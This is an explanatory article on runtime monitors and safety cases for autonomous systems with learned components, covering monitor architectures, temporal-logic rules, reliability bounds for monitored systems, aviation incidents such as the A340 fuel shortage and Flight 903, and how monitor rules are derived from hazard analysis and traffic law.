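# Runtime monitoring of learned components in autonomous systems: which rules and claims can be trusted at the start

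## What does a runtime monitor check, and what does a safety case claim?

A runtime monitor checks a rule while an autonomous system operates, and triggers an alarm or a response when the system breaks the rule. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Developers write the safety case before deployment, and the monitor runs afterwards. Both matter most for systems with learned components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of programming by hand. Both start from rules, thresholds and assumptions that someone must choose before the system has any operating record.

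Take a car that drives itself through a city at up to 15 metres per second (54 km/h). A camera feeds a neural network, which draws a box around each object in the picture and labels it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a road sign and so on. The developers set a safety requirement: the network must report any vehicle or person in the car's lane before the car comes within 40 metres. They also fit a monitor, which measures the gap ahead by radar and compares it with a safe gap. If the gap becomes too small, the car abandons its planned path and brakes to a stop in its lane. That braking is the fallback, the simpler or safer behaviour to which a system switches after an alarm. (The numbers for this car are illustrative, here and below.)

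### Why the network needs a monitor

For ordinary software, engineers write a detailed specification and check the program against it. Machine learning largely replaces that specification with a set of examples, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. For a network that processes images, no document specifies the correct output for every possible image. Tests can cover only a sample of those images, because a single high-definition frame contains over six million numbers, and weather, light and unfamiliar objects vary endlessly.

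Several kinds of error can go undetected. A detector may miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed. It may read a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a sign meant for the exit lane can cause a crash. It may also confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. The harm depends on where the car is and how the rest of the system uses the detector's output.

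Mathematical proof doesn't solve this problem, at least for now. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that formal verification scales poorly to large networks and that engineers often lack a precise property to prove. So designers look for an arrangement that can keep the car safe even when the network is wrong.

### Doer, checker and fallback

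*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The doer is the normal driving system, including its learned components. It takes data from cameras, radar, lidar (laser ranging) and maps, and proposes a path or a command. The checker examines the proposal and outputs "allow" or "intervene". If it outputs "intervene", a selector can reject the proposal or hand control to a fallback.

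The Autonomous, an industry community for self-driving technology, has a working group of companies and academics called Safety & Architecture, which compared the published architectures for highly automated driving. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving*, the most suitable ones shared this pattern. The Simplex architecture from control engineering is closely related. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes it as an advanced controller that drives well but is hard to verify, a baseline controller simple enough to verify, and a module that switches between them. In the terms of Zheng and colleagues, the design separates capability from authority, because the learned controller, however capable, commands the vehicle only while the monitored conditions hold.

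We therefore have to trust a small checker and a simple fallback instead of a large network. This works only if the parts don't fail together. In safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) warn that a sensor and its guard can fail from a common cause when they rely on similar input. The city car's monitor uses radar for this reason. If it took the gap from the neural network, it would raise no alarm for a van that the network missed. Fraunhofer lists achieving sufficient independence between the parts as a key difficulty in real hardware.

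The fallback needs as much scrutiny as the doer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines a "minimal risk manoeuvre" that ends with the vehicle stopped in a stable state. Stopping is usually sensible for a car on a city street, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives the example of a drone whose emergency landing could bring it down in trees or on a road.

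Unnecessary fallbacks also have drawbacks, so developers can't set the monitor to intervene at the slightest doubt. A monitor can stay silent when there is danger (a missed alarm) or intervene when there is none (a false alarm). Salako and Muhammad constructed a synthetic log in which both errors occur in similar situations. In one entry, the car is travelling at 14.8 metres per second, 22.4 metres from an object, and closing on it at 7.3 metres per second. The monitor intervenes, although the car could safely have continued. Two entries later, the distance is 20.9 metres and the closing speed is the same, but the monitor lets the car continue when it should have intervened.

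### What the monitor looks at

The gap monitor checks the behaviour of the whole system, so its rule applies whether the car came too close because of the network, the planner or the brakes. Such rules suit cases where engineers can measure the vehicle's state and specify the hazard. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the cases where safety monitors have traditionally been used. The drawback is that the monitor reacts late, because the gap shrinks only after something has already gone wrong.

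A monitor can instead check the learned component's inputs or outputs. It might flag a picture unlike anything in the training data, or an object whose label changes from one frame to the next. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of comparing the distance from lidar with the distance from a stereo camera. Such checks can give earlier warning, but their rules are harder to write. Nobody knows what a safe value for a neuron would be, so engineers often fit these monitors to data as well. Dario and colleagues stress that an unfamiliar picture does not imply an error, since a network may handle a strange picture correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

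Finally, a monitor can check the assumptions behind a guarantee. The most common set of assumptions is the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day, in which the developers intend the system to operate. For example, if the developers tested the city car only in daylight, a monitor can use a light sensor to raise an alarm at nightfall. Unlike the gap alarm, this one means that the daylight tests no longer give a reason to expect the car to drive well, although it may still be doing so.

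Some assumptions cannot be monitored at runtime. Zheng and colleagues mention properties that depend on hidden physical states or on the future, and others that take too long to compute while the vehicle moves. The grip between tyre and road, for example, is a hidden state because a car can measure little about it until it brakes.

### One rule, five readings

A computer can check a rule only if the rule is exact. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about how measured quantities may change over time. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary comparisons of numbers. The city car's rule in English is "the gap always stays at or above the safe gap". Over a period of four seconds, STL expresses it as

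$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}\,\bigl(d(t) - s(t) \ge 0\bigr)$$

where $d(t)$ is the measured gap at time $t$, $s(t)$ is the safe gap, and $\mathbf{G}$ stands for "always" (from "globally"). Suppose the developers set the safe gap to the distance the car covers in two seconds at its current speed. The vehicle ahead slows down, and the monitor takes one reading per second:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Safe gap (m) | Margin (m) | Gap large enough? |
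|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 38 | 30 | +8 | yes |
| 1 | 15 | 35 | 30 | +5 | yes |
| 2 | 15 | 31 | 30 | +1 | yes |
| 3 | 13 | 25 | 26 | −1 | no |
| 4 | 9 | 23 | 18 | +5 | yes |

"Always" requires every reading to pass, so the verdict for the whole trace is no, even though four readings out of five are fine. The breach at three seconds is final, and the recovery a second later can't undo it. (Before that moment the monitor could report only that no breach had happened yet.)

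STL also gives a number for how far the rule holds or fails. For an "always" rule this is the smallest margin on the trace:

$$\rho = \min(8,\ 5,\ 1,\ -1,\ 5) = -1$$

The rule fails by one metre, though over the first three readings alone it would have held by one metre. The verdict is yes at each of those three readings, but the margin falls from 8 to 5 to 1 metres, so a monitor that tracks the margin could begin to slow the car before any breach. However, the margin is the distance to a threshold that the developers chose, and it matches the distance to a crash only as well as that threshold fits the road.

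The rule was easy to write because radar measures the gap as a number. A camera image doesn't directly provide such a number, so formal rules for learned perception remain an open problem. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes converting each observation into a vector and writing rules about its distance from a target vector.

### A small safety case

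A rule in a monitor covers one condition, whereas a safety case is an argument that the system as a whole is acceptable. Developers build this argument by breaking a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. A claim is a statement that can be true or false and must be true for the argument to hold. Many developers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard notation for diagrams in which claims appear as "goals" and pieces of evidence as "solutions". The diagram also has boxes for context, meaning the conditions under which a claim applies, and for assumptions, meaning statements taken as given.

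Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, give part of a GSN safety case for a vehicle's object detector. Here is a reduced version, with the details of the city car filled in:

- Claim: the detector reports any vehicle or person in the lane before the car comes within 40 metres.
  - Context: city streets, daylight, dry or wet roads, speeds up to 15 metres per second.
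  - Assumption: the camera keeps its calibration between services.
  - Sub-claim: the detector passes the relevant tests. Evidence: the test results.
  - Sub-claim: the tests are sufficient for the conditions in the context. Evidence: a report on the choice of tests.
  - Sub-claim: the test car represents the cars that customers will ride in. Evidence: a report comparing the two.
  - Sub-claim: the design contains no errors that could contribute to a hazard. Evidence: a design review.

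The test results alone prove little. If the production cars carry the camera at a different height, the results remain true but no longer support the top claim. Writing down such dependencies lets a reviewer challenge them one at a time and helps developers work out what to monitor after deployment. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy acknowledge that a safety case inevitably rests on predictions and assumptions, some of which may be wrong from the start, while others may become wrong when the system or its surroundings change.

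A full safety case must also cover the monitor's own rule. For the city car, it would need to include the claim that a two-second gap leaves enough room to stop. This is a supported claim if the developers back it with argument and evidence, but an assumption, as Bloomfield and colleagues define the term, if they only assert it.

Regulators now rely heavily on safety cases. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which officials expect to take effect in January 2027 (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The proposal requires manufacturers to document a safety case and to keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The draft set no single performance figure for a vehicle to reach, as the law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026),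 so much depends on the quality of the manufacturer's argument.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether the system or monitor meets its stated rule, from validation, which means checking whether the rule is the right one.

Verifying the gap monitor is fairly easy. Engineers can feed it the five readings above and confirm that the alarm comes at three seconds. Because the program is short, they can also prove that it compares the two distances correctly for every possible input, but neither the test nor the proof shows whether two seconds is the right choice.

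Suppose the car's brakes take half a second to engage. On a dry road, where it can decelerate at 7.5 m/s², the car stops from full speed in 22.5 metres, within the safe gap of 30 metres. On a wet road covered in leaves, it may manage only 3 m/s² and need 45 metres. If a van is stopped in the lane, the monitor raises its alarm at 30 metres, as the rule requires, and the fallback brakes as hard as the tyres allow, but the car still hits the van at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). Wet roads are within the operational design domain, so a monitor that checks whether the car has left that domain would not raise an alarm.

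The rule may also omit a danger. A cyclist crossing from a side street does not appear in the gap ahead until the last moment, whatever the threshold. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask developers to show that their requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Zheng and colleagues observe that even a consistent formal specification can fail to express what its writers intended. A monitor can pass verification in full against a wrong rule, and further tests against that rule will not reveal the mistake.

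## What is a monitor worth if its rule may be wrong?

A monitor with a flawed rule may still prevent most accidents. Bugs and broken sensors can also make a monitor fail, even if its rule is good, so deciding how far to rely on a monitor requires estimating these problems separately from flaws in the rule. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to do this for a complex system with a simple monitor. Its examples come from nuclear plants and airliners and involve conventional software, not learned components.

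### Two reliable channels

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can each shut down its reactor on their own. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one in a thousand demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. The protection fails only if both systems fail on the same demand.

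If two channels each fail once in a thousand demands, the chance that both fail on the same demand is one in a million only if their failures are independent. Experiments with separately developed programs have shown that failures generally aren't independent. Some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the demand is probably a hard one, and the other channel is more likely to fail too.

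An illustrative case shows how much this can matter. Say that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on 10% of the hard demands and never on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in a thousand overall. On a hard demand, though, both fail together 1% of the time, even if nothing else links them. The pair therefore fails on one demand in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as the multiplication suggested. The general formula is

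$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the overall failure probabilities, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are each channel's chance of failing on a particular demand. The covariance measures how far the two channels struggle with the same demands. In this example it makes up 99% of the answer, and for a real pair of channels assessors typically don't know it.

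### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by claiming that the simpler channel may be perfect, rather than that it fails rarely. A perfect channel will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. For a monitor, this means raising an alarm every time the main system violates the safety property in question.

Assessors can't be certain that a monitor is perfect, so they give it a probability of imperfection, $P_B$. One way to understand this number is to imagine all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same task, with the same checks. $P_B$ is the share of those programs that contain at least one critical fault.

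Rushby points out in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* that testing a monitor can establish failure probabilities only down to about $10^{-4}$. Demonstrating the rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour that aviation demands of flight-critical functions would take 114,000 years. The alternative is to claim that the monitor is perfect and support the claim with a proof, which covers every input at once and is feasible for a program as short as the city car's gap monitor. The proof is still only evidence of perfection, because it compares the program with a specification that may itself be wrong.

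To derive the bound, let $f_A$ be the rate per hour at which the main system violates the safety property, and let $\delta t$ be a very short period.

1. The chance that the main system fails during this period is about $f_A\,\delta t$.
2. If the main system fails and the monitor stays silent, the monitor must be imperfect, because a perfect one would have raised the alarm. So the chance of an undetected failure is at most the chance that the main system fails *and* the monitor is imperfect.
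3. Whether the monitor contains a fault is a fixed fact about the program, the same at every moment and on every road. If $f_A$ is known, learning that the monitor has a fault tells us nothing about whether the main system will fail in the next second. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, which gives $f_A\,\delta t \times P_B$.
4. Dividing by $\delta t$ turns this back into a rate:

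$$\text{rate of undetected failure} \le f_A \times P_B$$

The bound is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure, although a monitor with one obscure bug would probably catch most of them. This assumption means assessors don't need to know which failures a faulty monitor would miss, so the bound has no covariance term.

The bound covers only undetected failures. An accident can still follow a correct alarm, as when the city car slides into the van on wet leaves. Littlewood and Rushby leave recovery after an alarm to future work, so the fallback needs a separate argument.

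### Doubts, shared sensors and false alarms

Nobody knows $f_A$ or $P_B$ exactly, so assessors have only beliefs about them, and these beliefs may be dependent. If the main system fails in testing, assessors may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and then trust the monitor less as well. Littlewood and Rushby argue that assessors can plausibly treat the two beliefs as independent for a monitored system, because the monitor's job is so different from that of the system it checks. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, however, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) state that an assessor's beliefs about the channels of a two-channel system will not be independent.

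Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found a way round this, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the main channel fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that the probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000. The doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the whole system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. A later section explains conservative Bayesian inference, which applies similar caution to a system's first day of operation.

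Shared hardware, which the city car avoids by giving its monitor a radar, is a separate problem. Littlewood and Rushby add a term $M_1$ for the rate of undetected failures that come from shared sensors and mechanisms:

$$\text{rate of undetected failure} \le M_1 + f_A \times P_B$$

For an illustrative example, let the main system fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours ($f_A = 10^{-4}$ per hour), let the monitor have one chance in a thousand of being imperfect ($P_B = 10^{-3}$), and let shared parts cause one undetected failure in a million hours ($M_1 = 10^{-6}$). The bound is then

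$$10^{-6} + 10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 1.1 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour.}$$

The monitor has cut the rate of undetected failure by a factor of about 90, and most of the remaining undetected failures come from parts it shares with the system it checks. A separate sensor might reduce these failures, but further proofs about the monitor's code would hardly help.

False alarms need their own bound, because only the monitor can cause them. A monitor that is perfect in this respect never raises one. An imperfect monitor raises them at some rate $F_{B2}$, so

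$$\text{rate of false alarms} \le M_2 + F_{B2} \times P_{B2}$$

where $P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to false alarms, and $M_2$ again covers shared mechanisms. The main system's low failure rate, which did so much to reduce the other bound, does not appear. If a false alarm would be dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that assessors may need a $P_{B2}$ as small as $10^{-6}$. Testing can relax this. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would raise false alarms at a rate of only about $10^{-3}$, a $P_{B2}$ of about $10^{-3}$ may be enough.

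To judge a monitor as a whole, they multiply each bound by the severity of that kind of failure and add the results. A monitor that prevents rare disasters may therefore still not be worth using if its false alarms do enough harm.

### A rule that leaves out 5% of the danger

So far the calculation has assumed that the monitor checks the right property. If its rule doesn't cover 5% of the main system's dangerous failures, the monitor will miss that 5% even if its code is flawless. This adds 5% of $10^{-4}$, or $5 \times 10^{-6}$, undetected dangerous failures per hour.

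| Illustrative case | Undetected failures per hour (upper bound) | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 hours |
| Monitor with the right rule and no shared parts | $10^{-7}$ | 10 million hours |
| The same monitor with shared parts | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 900,000 hours |
| The same again, with a rule that omits 5% of failures | $6.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 160,000 hours |

The gap in the rule now contributes more than everything else combined. Making the monitor a thousand times less likely to be imperfect would lower the last figure only from $6.1 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6.0 \times 10^{-6}$. Halving the omissions would lower it to $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$.

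Littlewood and Rushby decided against counting a flaw in the rule as another imperfection and including it in $P_B$. A rule is a model of something in the outside world, and it works better in some situations than in others. The two-second gap, for example, is enough on a dry road but not on wet leaves. The rule's fidelity, meaning how closely breaches of the rule match the dangerous events, therefore varies from one occasion to the next. That makes it a matter of reliability rather than perfection, which has to hold on every occasion. Including flaws in the rule would also push $P_B$ close to 1, because almost any rule about the physical world will fail somewhere, and the bound would then not reflect the 95% of failures that the monitor does catch.

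However, treating fidelity as reliability brings back the problem of the two channels. The 5% has to be a share of the main system's failures, not of the dangerous situations it meets. Suppose crossing cyclists, whom the gap rule doesn't describe, make up 5% of the city car's dangerous encounters. If the neural network is bad at detecting cyclists, they might account for half of its dangerous failures, and the rule would then add $5 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, ten times the figure above. To estimate the share of failures, developers would need to know where the network fails, which a list of hazards doesn't show.

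### The A340 that ran short of fuel with 25 tonnes on board

Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the two kinds of error with two incidents on Airbus aircraft. On 8 February 2005, an A340-600 (G-VATL) was flying from Hong Kong to London with 311 people on board. About eleven hours after take-off, engine 1 lost power for lack of fuel, and engine 4 began to lose power a few minutes later. The aircraft still carried more than 25 tonnes of fuel, but most of it was in tanks that weren't feeding those engines. The captain opened the valves that connect the engines' fuel supplies, engine 4 recovered, and the crew landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

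The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007) describes an aircraft in which each engine draws fuel from its own inner tank, and two computers keep these tanks supplied from the other tanks. The computer with the better health score takes command. The automatic transfers ceased nearly eight hours before engine 1 stopped. The investigators concluded that the commanding computer had lost both the outputs that operate the pumps and valves and the data lines that carry warnings to the cockpit. The second computer probably had an even worse health score, so it did not take over.

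A separate device measured the fuel and could signal that an inner tank was almost empty. But the designers had programmed the flight warning computer to ignore this signal unless both fuel computers had failed. One of them was still working, so the pilots received no low-fuel warning. The investigators don't explain this choice, but Littlewood and Rushby suggest it was meant to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer has more sensor data and can judge the fuel level more accurately. If so, the designers reduced false alarms by making the backup warning depend on the system it was meant to back up.

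The investigation supports this outline but corrects some of it. Littlewood and Rushby write that two engines flamed out, but engine 4 recovered before it stopped. They also leave out a software fault. Each fuel computer had an internal monitor that calculated the fuel level by a different method and should have cut off the computer's outputs if a low-fuel warning failed to go out. An error in the installed software had removed this ability. The European Aviation Safety Agency reported in its *Airworthiness Directive* (2006) that this fault had made the problem worse. So the aircraft had an imperfect monitor as well as a badly chosen rule.

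Littlewood and Rushby propose monitoring how this aircraft's fuel is distributed among the tanks, because a bad distribution appears long before a tank runs low. The report supports their reasoning, since seven minutes after the transfers stopped, the tank for engine 1 had fallen below its normal minimum while more than five tonnes remained in the centre tank. But the report also shows that the aircraft already had a warning for this condition, which the commanding fuel computer should have sent at that moment over the data lines that had failed. A better rule would have helped only if its warning had an independent route to the cockpit, so the weakness lay at least as much in the shared mechanisms ($M_1$) as in the rule.

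False alarms may have mattered too, because people are less likely to act on a real alarm after hundreds of false ones. Littlewood and Rushby consider false alarms fairly harmless in a fuel system, since the pilots would only work through a checklist. But crews on this type of aircraft could expect a fuel-computer fault message on about half their flights, mostly because two processors in the computer had drifted out of step. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that these messages had become so routine that crews effectively disregarded them after a reset. When one computer on G-VATL failed to reset after take-off, it caused the pilots no additional concern.

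The investigators recommended that the backup signal trigger a warning whatever the state of the fuel computers. EASA then required airlines to install new software and wiring by the end of 2007.

### Flight 903 and the blank displays

The incident on American Airlines Flight 903 involved a false alarm. On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300 from Boston levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida, and slowed until it stalled. It pitched and rolled violently for about 34 seconds and lost about 3,000 feet before the crew recovered. One passenger suffered serious injuries. During the upset, the main flight displays went blank for two or three seconds when, in the first officer's words, "the situation was at its gravest".

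The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced this to the computers that draw the displays. According to its *Safety Recommendation* (1998), these computers check the incoming data for changes that seem too fast to be real. If the measured roll angle changes by more than 40 degrees per second, the computer resets and tests itself, so that pilots don't see false readings. Flight 903 really was rolling that fast, so the data were accurate. Because the monitor did exactly what its rule required, a mathematical proof of its code would have found nothing wrong.

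Littlewood and Rushby's account differs slightly from the NTSB's. They write that the monitor detected a supposed fault in an avionics bus, a shared data line, and reset the bus, while the NTSB describes a reset of the display computers. They also write that losing the displays jeopardised the recovery. The NTSB warned that such a loss can critically affect a crew's ability to recover, but it did not blame the displays for this accident. Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary DCA97MA049* gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and use proper stall recovery techniques, and lists their misuse of the automatic throttle as a contributing factor. The pilots still had their standby instruments. The case is good evidence that a correctly working monitor can raise a false alarm at a critical time, but not that the alarm caused the upset.

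A second protective device on the aircraft, the A300's limiter on how far the rudder can move at a given airspeed, had a similar weakness. According to NTSB's *Previous Safety Recommendations Related to the Circumstances of the Flight 903 Accident* (2022), the limiter could keep up with the speed changes of normal commercial flight, up to about 2.4 knots per second in the relevant range. During the upset the airspeed rose by as much as 10 knots per second, and the rudder exceeded its design limit for about 20 seconds. Both devices worked in ordinary flight but not in an emergency, so a test programme made up mainly of ordinary flights would probably have given both excellent results.

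To fix the displays, the NTSB asked for new software that would not reset during an upset, which amounts to a better rule. Littlewood and Rushby doubted that anyone could build a monitor of much higher fidelity in that position. They preferred larger changes to the design, such as adding checksums, which are extra digits calculated from the data that no longer match if the data become corrupted. This seems more robust where corruption is the worry, because a checksum requires no assumption about how fast an airliner can roll, but it would not catch a sensor that measures the roll wrongly.

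### Taking the rule from the safety case

Littlewood and Rushby advise against taking a monitor's rule from the specification of the software it monitors. Developers of critical software put great effort into meeting the specification and usually succeed, so the faults that remain are often in the specification itself. Tools can generate a provably correct monitor from a formal rule, but if the rule repeats a mistake in the specification, the monitor will check for the wrong thing.

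They recommend taking the rule from the claims and assumptions of the safety case. A software specification mostly lists tasks, such as "open this valve when the tank falls below that level", whereas a safety case contains conditions that must remain true whatever the software does, such as "every engine's tank holds enough fuel". A monitor that checks such a condition can raise an alarm even when every component has met its own specification. The city car's gap rule is already a condition of this kind. Developers can also use the safety case to weigh the monitor's probability of imperfection, the fidelity of its rule and the consequences of its false alarms against each other.

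In a footnote, Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that, oddly, a sound safety case would make the monitor redundant, because the case should already show that the main system satisfies these claims. The monitor is there because the safety case may be flawed.

A monitor based on a safety case's claims can reveal a bad argument for a claim, but not a missing claim or a wrong threshold. Suppose the city car's safety case claims that the car always keeps a safe gap, and supports this with a mistaken analysis of the planner. The monitor measures the gap directly, so it can catch the resulting failures. But it won't check for crossing cyclists if the case never mentions them, and if the case defines a two-second gap as safe, the monitor won't flag that gap even if it is too short.

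### If the monitor is itself learned

Littlewood and Rushby had very simple monitors in mind, and they mention adaptive control only as future work. Many monitors for neural networks are themselves neural networks, so the reasoning may not apply to them.

The inequality still holds for a learned monitor, since a monitor that misses a failure is imperfect. But developers fit such a monitor to examples and expect it to make some mistakes, so $P_B$, the probability that it is imperfect, is practically 1. The bound is then $f_A$, the same as with no monitor. To claim any benefit, developers have to treat the monitor as a second reliable channel, and then they again need the covariance, which could well be large. If both networks learned from the same daytime pictures, a strange shape at dusk may cause the detector to miss a pedestrian and the monitor to flag nothing unusual.

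Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement from perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that a whole fleet would be unlikely to see a failure in its lifetime. This helps with simple software that might contain a very rare fault. It seems unlikely to help with a learned monitor, which would have to keep its failure probability that low on open-ended camera images, far below the $10^{-4}$ or so that testing can demonstrate.

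A more promising approach is to split the monitor in two. A learned component produces a score, and a short program compares it with a threshold. Engineers can prove the program correct and claim a small $P_B$ for it. Errors in the score then count against the rule's fidelity. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a score that stays below the threshold in 20% of dangerous failures adds $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, however good the program is. That 20% must be estimated from cases in which the detector actually failed, which are hard to collect on the road because the car has no ground truth to check the detector against.

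## Where do the first rules come from?

Developers have to write the monitor's rule before the car carries its first customer, even though a gap in that rule can lead to more undetected failures than any other cause. They can derive the rule from a hazard analysis, traffic law, physics, the claims in the safety case, or recorded driving. They can now also ask a language model to write it.

### From a missed stop sign to a percentage of frames

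In a hazard analysis, developers list the ways the vehicle could hurt someone, identify which component failures could cause that harm, and set limits on those failures. Paterson and colleagues describe how to do this for learned components in AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method for developing a component and its safety case together. Their worked example is a network that detects stop signs.

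The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. Four questions turn this into a requirement:

1. How many missed signs are acceptable? A comparison with a careful and competent human driver could give a permitted number per 1,000 miles.
2. How many stop signs does the car meet in 1,000 miles? Together with the first answer, this gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign.
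3. How many looks does the network get? The camera delivers many frames of each sign, so the frame rate and the car's decision logic determine in how many of them the network must find it.
4. How far away must the network find the sign? That depends on the car's top speed and on how well it brakes in the worst road conditions.

The resulting requirement is that the network detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres. The network must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position and report a non-existent stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames, because a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision.

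These requirements would suit any kind of detector. The next stage translates them into a measure for training and testing a network. Testers compare each box the detector draws with the correct one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Mean average precision, a standard score, combines this overlap with the share of real signs the network finds and the share of its detections that are correct. Paterson and colleagues require a score of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and hidden or damaged signs. Domain experts or a simulation must then confirm that a network meeting the translated requirements also meets the original ones.

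An engineer who doubts the 0.90 can therefore trace it back to a number of missed signs and dispute any step in between. But some steps lose information. Suppose the camera records 10 frames per second. At 15 m/s the car covers the last 80 metres in just over five seconds and gets about 53 frames of each sign. If the network misses 5% of frames at random, it still detects every sign dozens of times. Another network might detect 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never detect the twentieth, perhaps because its paint has faded. It also succeeds in 95% of frames, but the car runs one stop sign in 20. This second network would pass a 95% requirement if the tester pooled all the frames, but would fail if the tester applied the requirement to each sign separately.

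The limit on false reports has a similar problem. At 10 frames per second, a false report in 1% of frames means a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average. That is tolerable only if the car waits until the network reports the sign in several frames before it brakes, so the network's requirement is safe only with a particular decision rule. Combining the requirements into one score makes this worse, because a gain in one kind of accuracy can offset a loss in another. Paterson and colleagues themselves warn that a single value can rarely define safe performance, and they ask developers to show that 0.90 satisfies all three of the original requirements.

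The fourth question also exposes a mistake in the city car's requirement. The network must report any vehicle or person before the car comes within 40 metres, but the car needs 45 metres to stop on wet leaves. A network that meets the requirement can still report a stopped van too late.

Hazard analysis can't supply a rule for a hazard that nobody listed. AMLAS takes the vehicle's safety requirements as input, and its safety case template includes the assumption that the earlier analysis identified them correctly. This assumption failed when developers applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, and clinical use revealed hazardous conditions that the design stages had missed. In one, the system correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the tissue on its map.

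### A traffic law with the word "generally" in it

Traffic law gives developers rules that already have public authority, but legislators wrote them for people. The German road traffic regulations (StVO) require that the distance to the vehicle ahead generally be large enough for a driver to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. A team whose work appears in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) asked legal experts to define each term in this rule. They defined "large enough" through the stopping distance, which depends on speed, braking distance and the driver's reaction time.

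"Generally" was harder to define because it allows for exceptions, such as pulling away after a wait in traffic. The team therefore wrote two versions of the rule. Satisfying the strict version guarantees that a car complies with the law, and breaking the lenient version proves that it doesn't. If a car breaks the strict version but satisfies the lenient one, a monitor can't determine whether it complied. A partial definition for the lenient version covers only vehicles outside a convoy and speeds above 10 m/s. In slower traffic, such as the 9 m/s at the end of the city car's five readings, a monitor using this definition would report no violation however small the gap became. Developers would monitor the strict version to avoid any offence, while investigators would need the lenient version to prove one.

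Even a law without vague words leaves choices open. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, simulated a robot arm that pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 cm wide. The law forbade the centre cell. But does the cube enter that cell when its centre crosses the line, or as soon as an edge does? And does the law apply during the whole push or only where the cube comes to rest? They scored the same 400 runs of a law-abiding planner in all four ways:

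| What counts as entering | Compliance along the whole path | Compliance at rest only |
|---|---|---|
| The cube's centre enters | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Any part of the cube enters | 65.5% | 83.3% |

The robot behaved identically in all four cases, yet its compliance ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%. Waldner and colleagues conclude that each rule should come with the measurable version its drafters had in mind, so others can audit the engineer's choice.

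The experiment also shows how errors in perception affect a legal rule. The planner used a learned model to predict from camera images where each push would leave the cube. These predictions were off by 3.1 cm on average, and by at least 19 cm, more than the width of a cell, in the worst 1% of cases. With the full set of laws in force and the strictest scoring, the planner complied in 64.7% of runs, compared with 93% for a planner that knew the true positions. One law required the robot to move the cube out of the centre if it had strayed there, but in 68 of the 129 times this law took effect, the cube was not in the centre. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the forbidden zone raised compliance to 88.7%, so much of the shortfall could be fixed without a better law.

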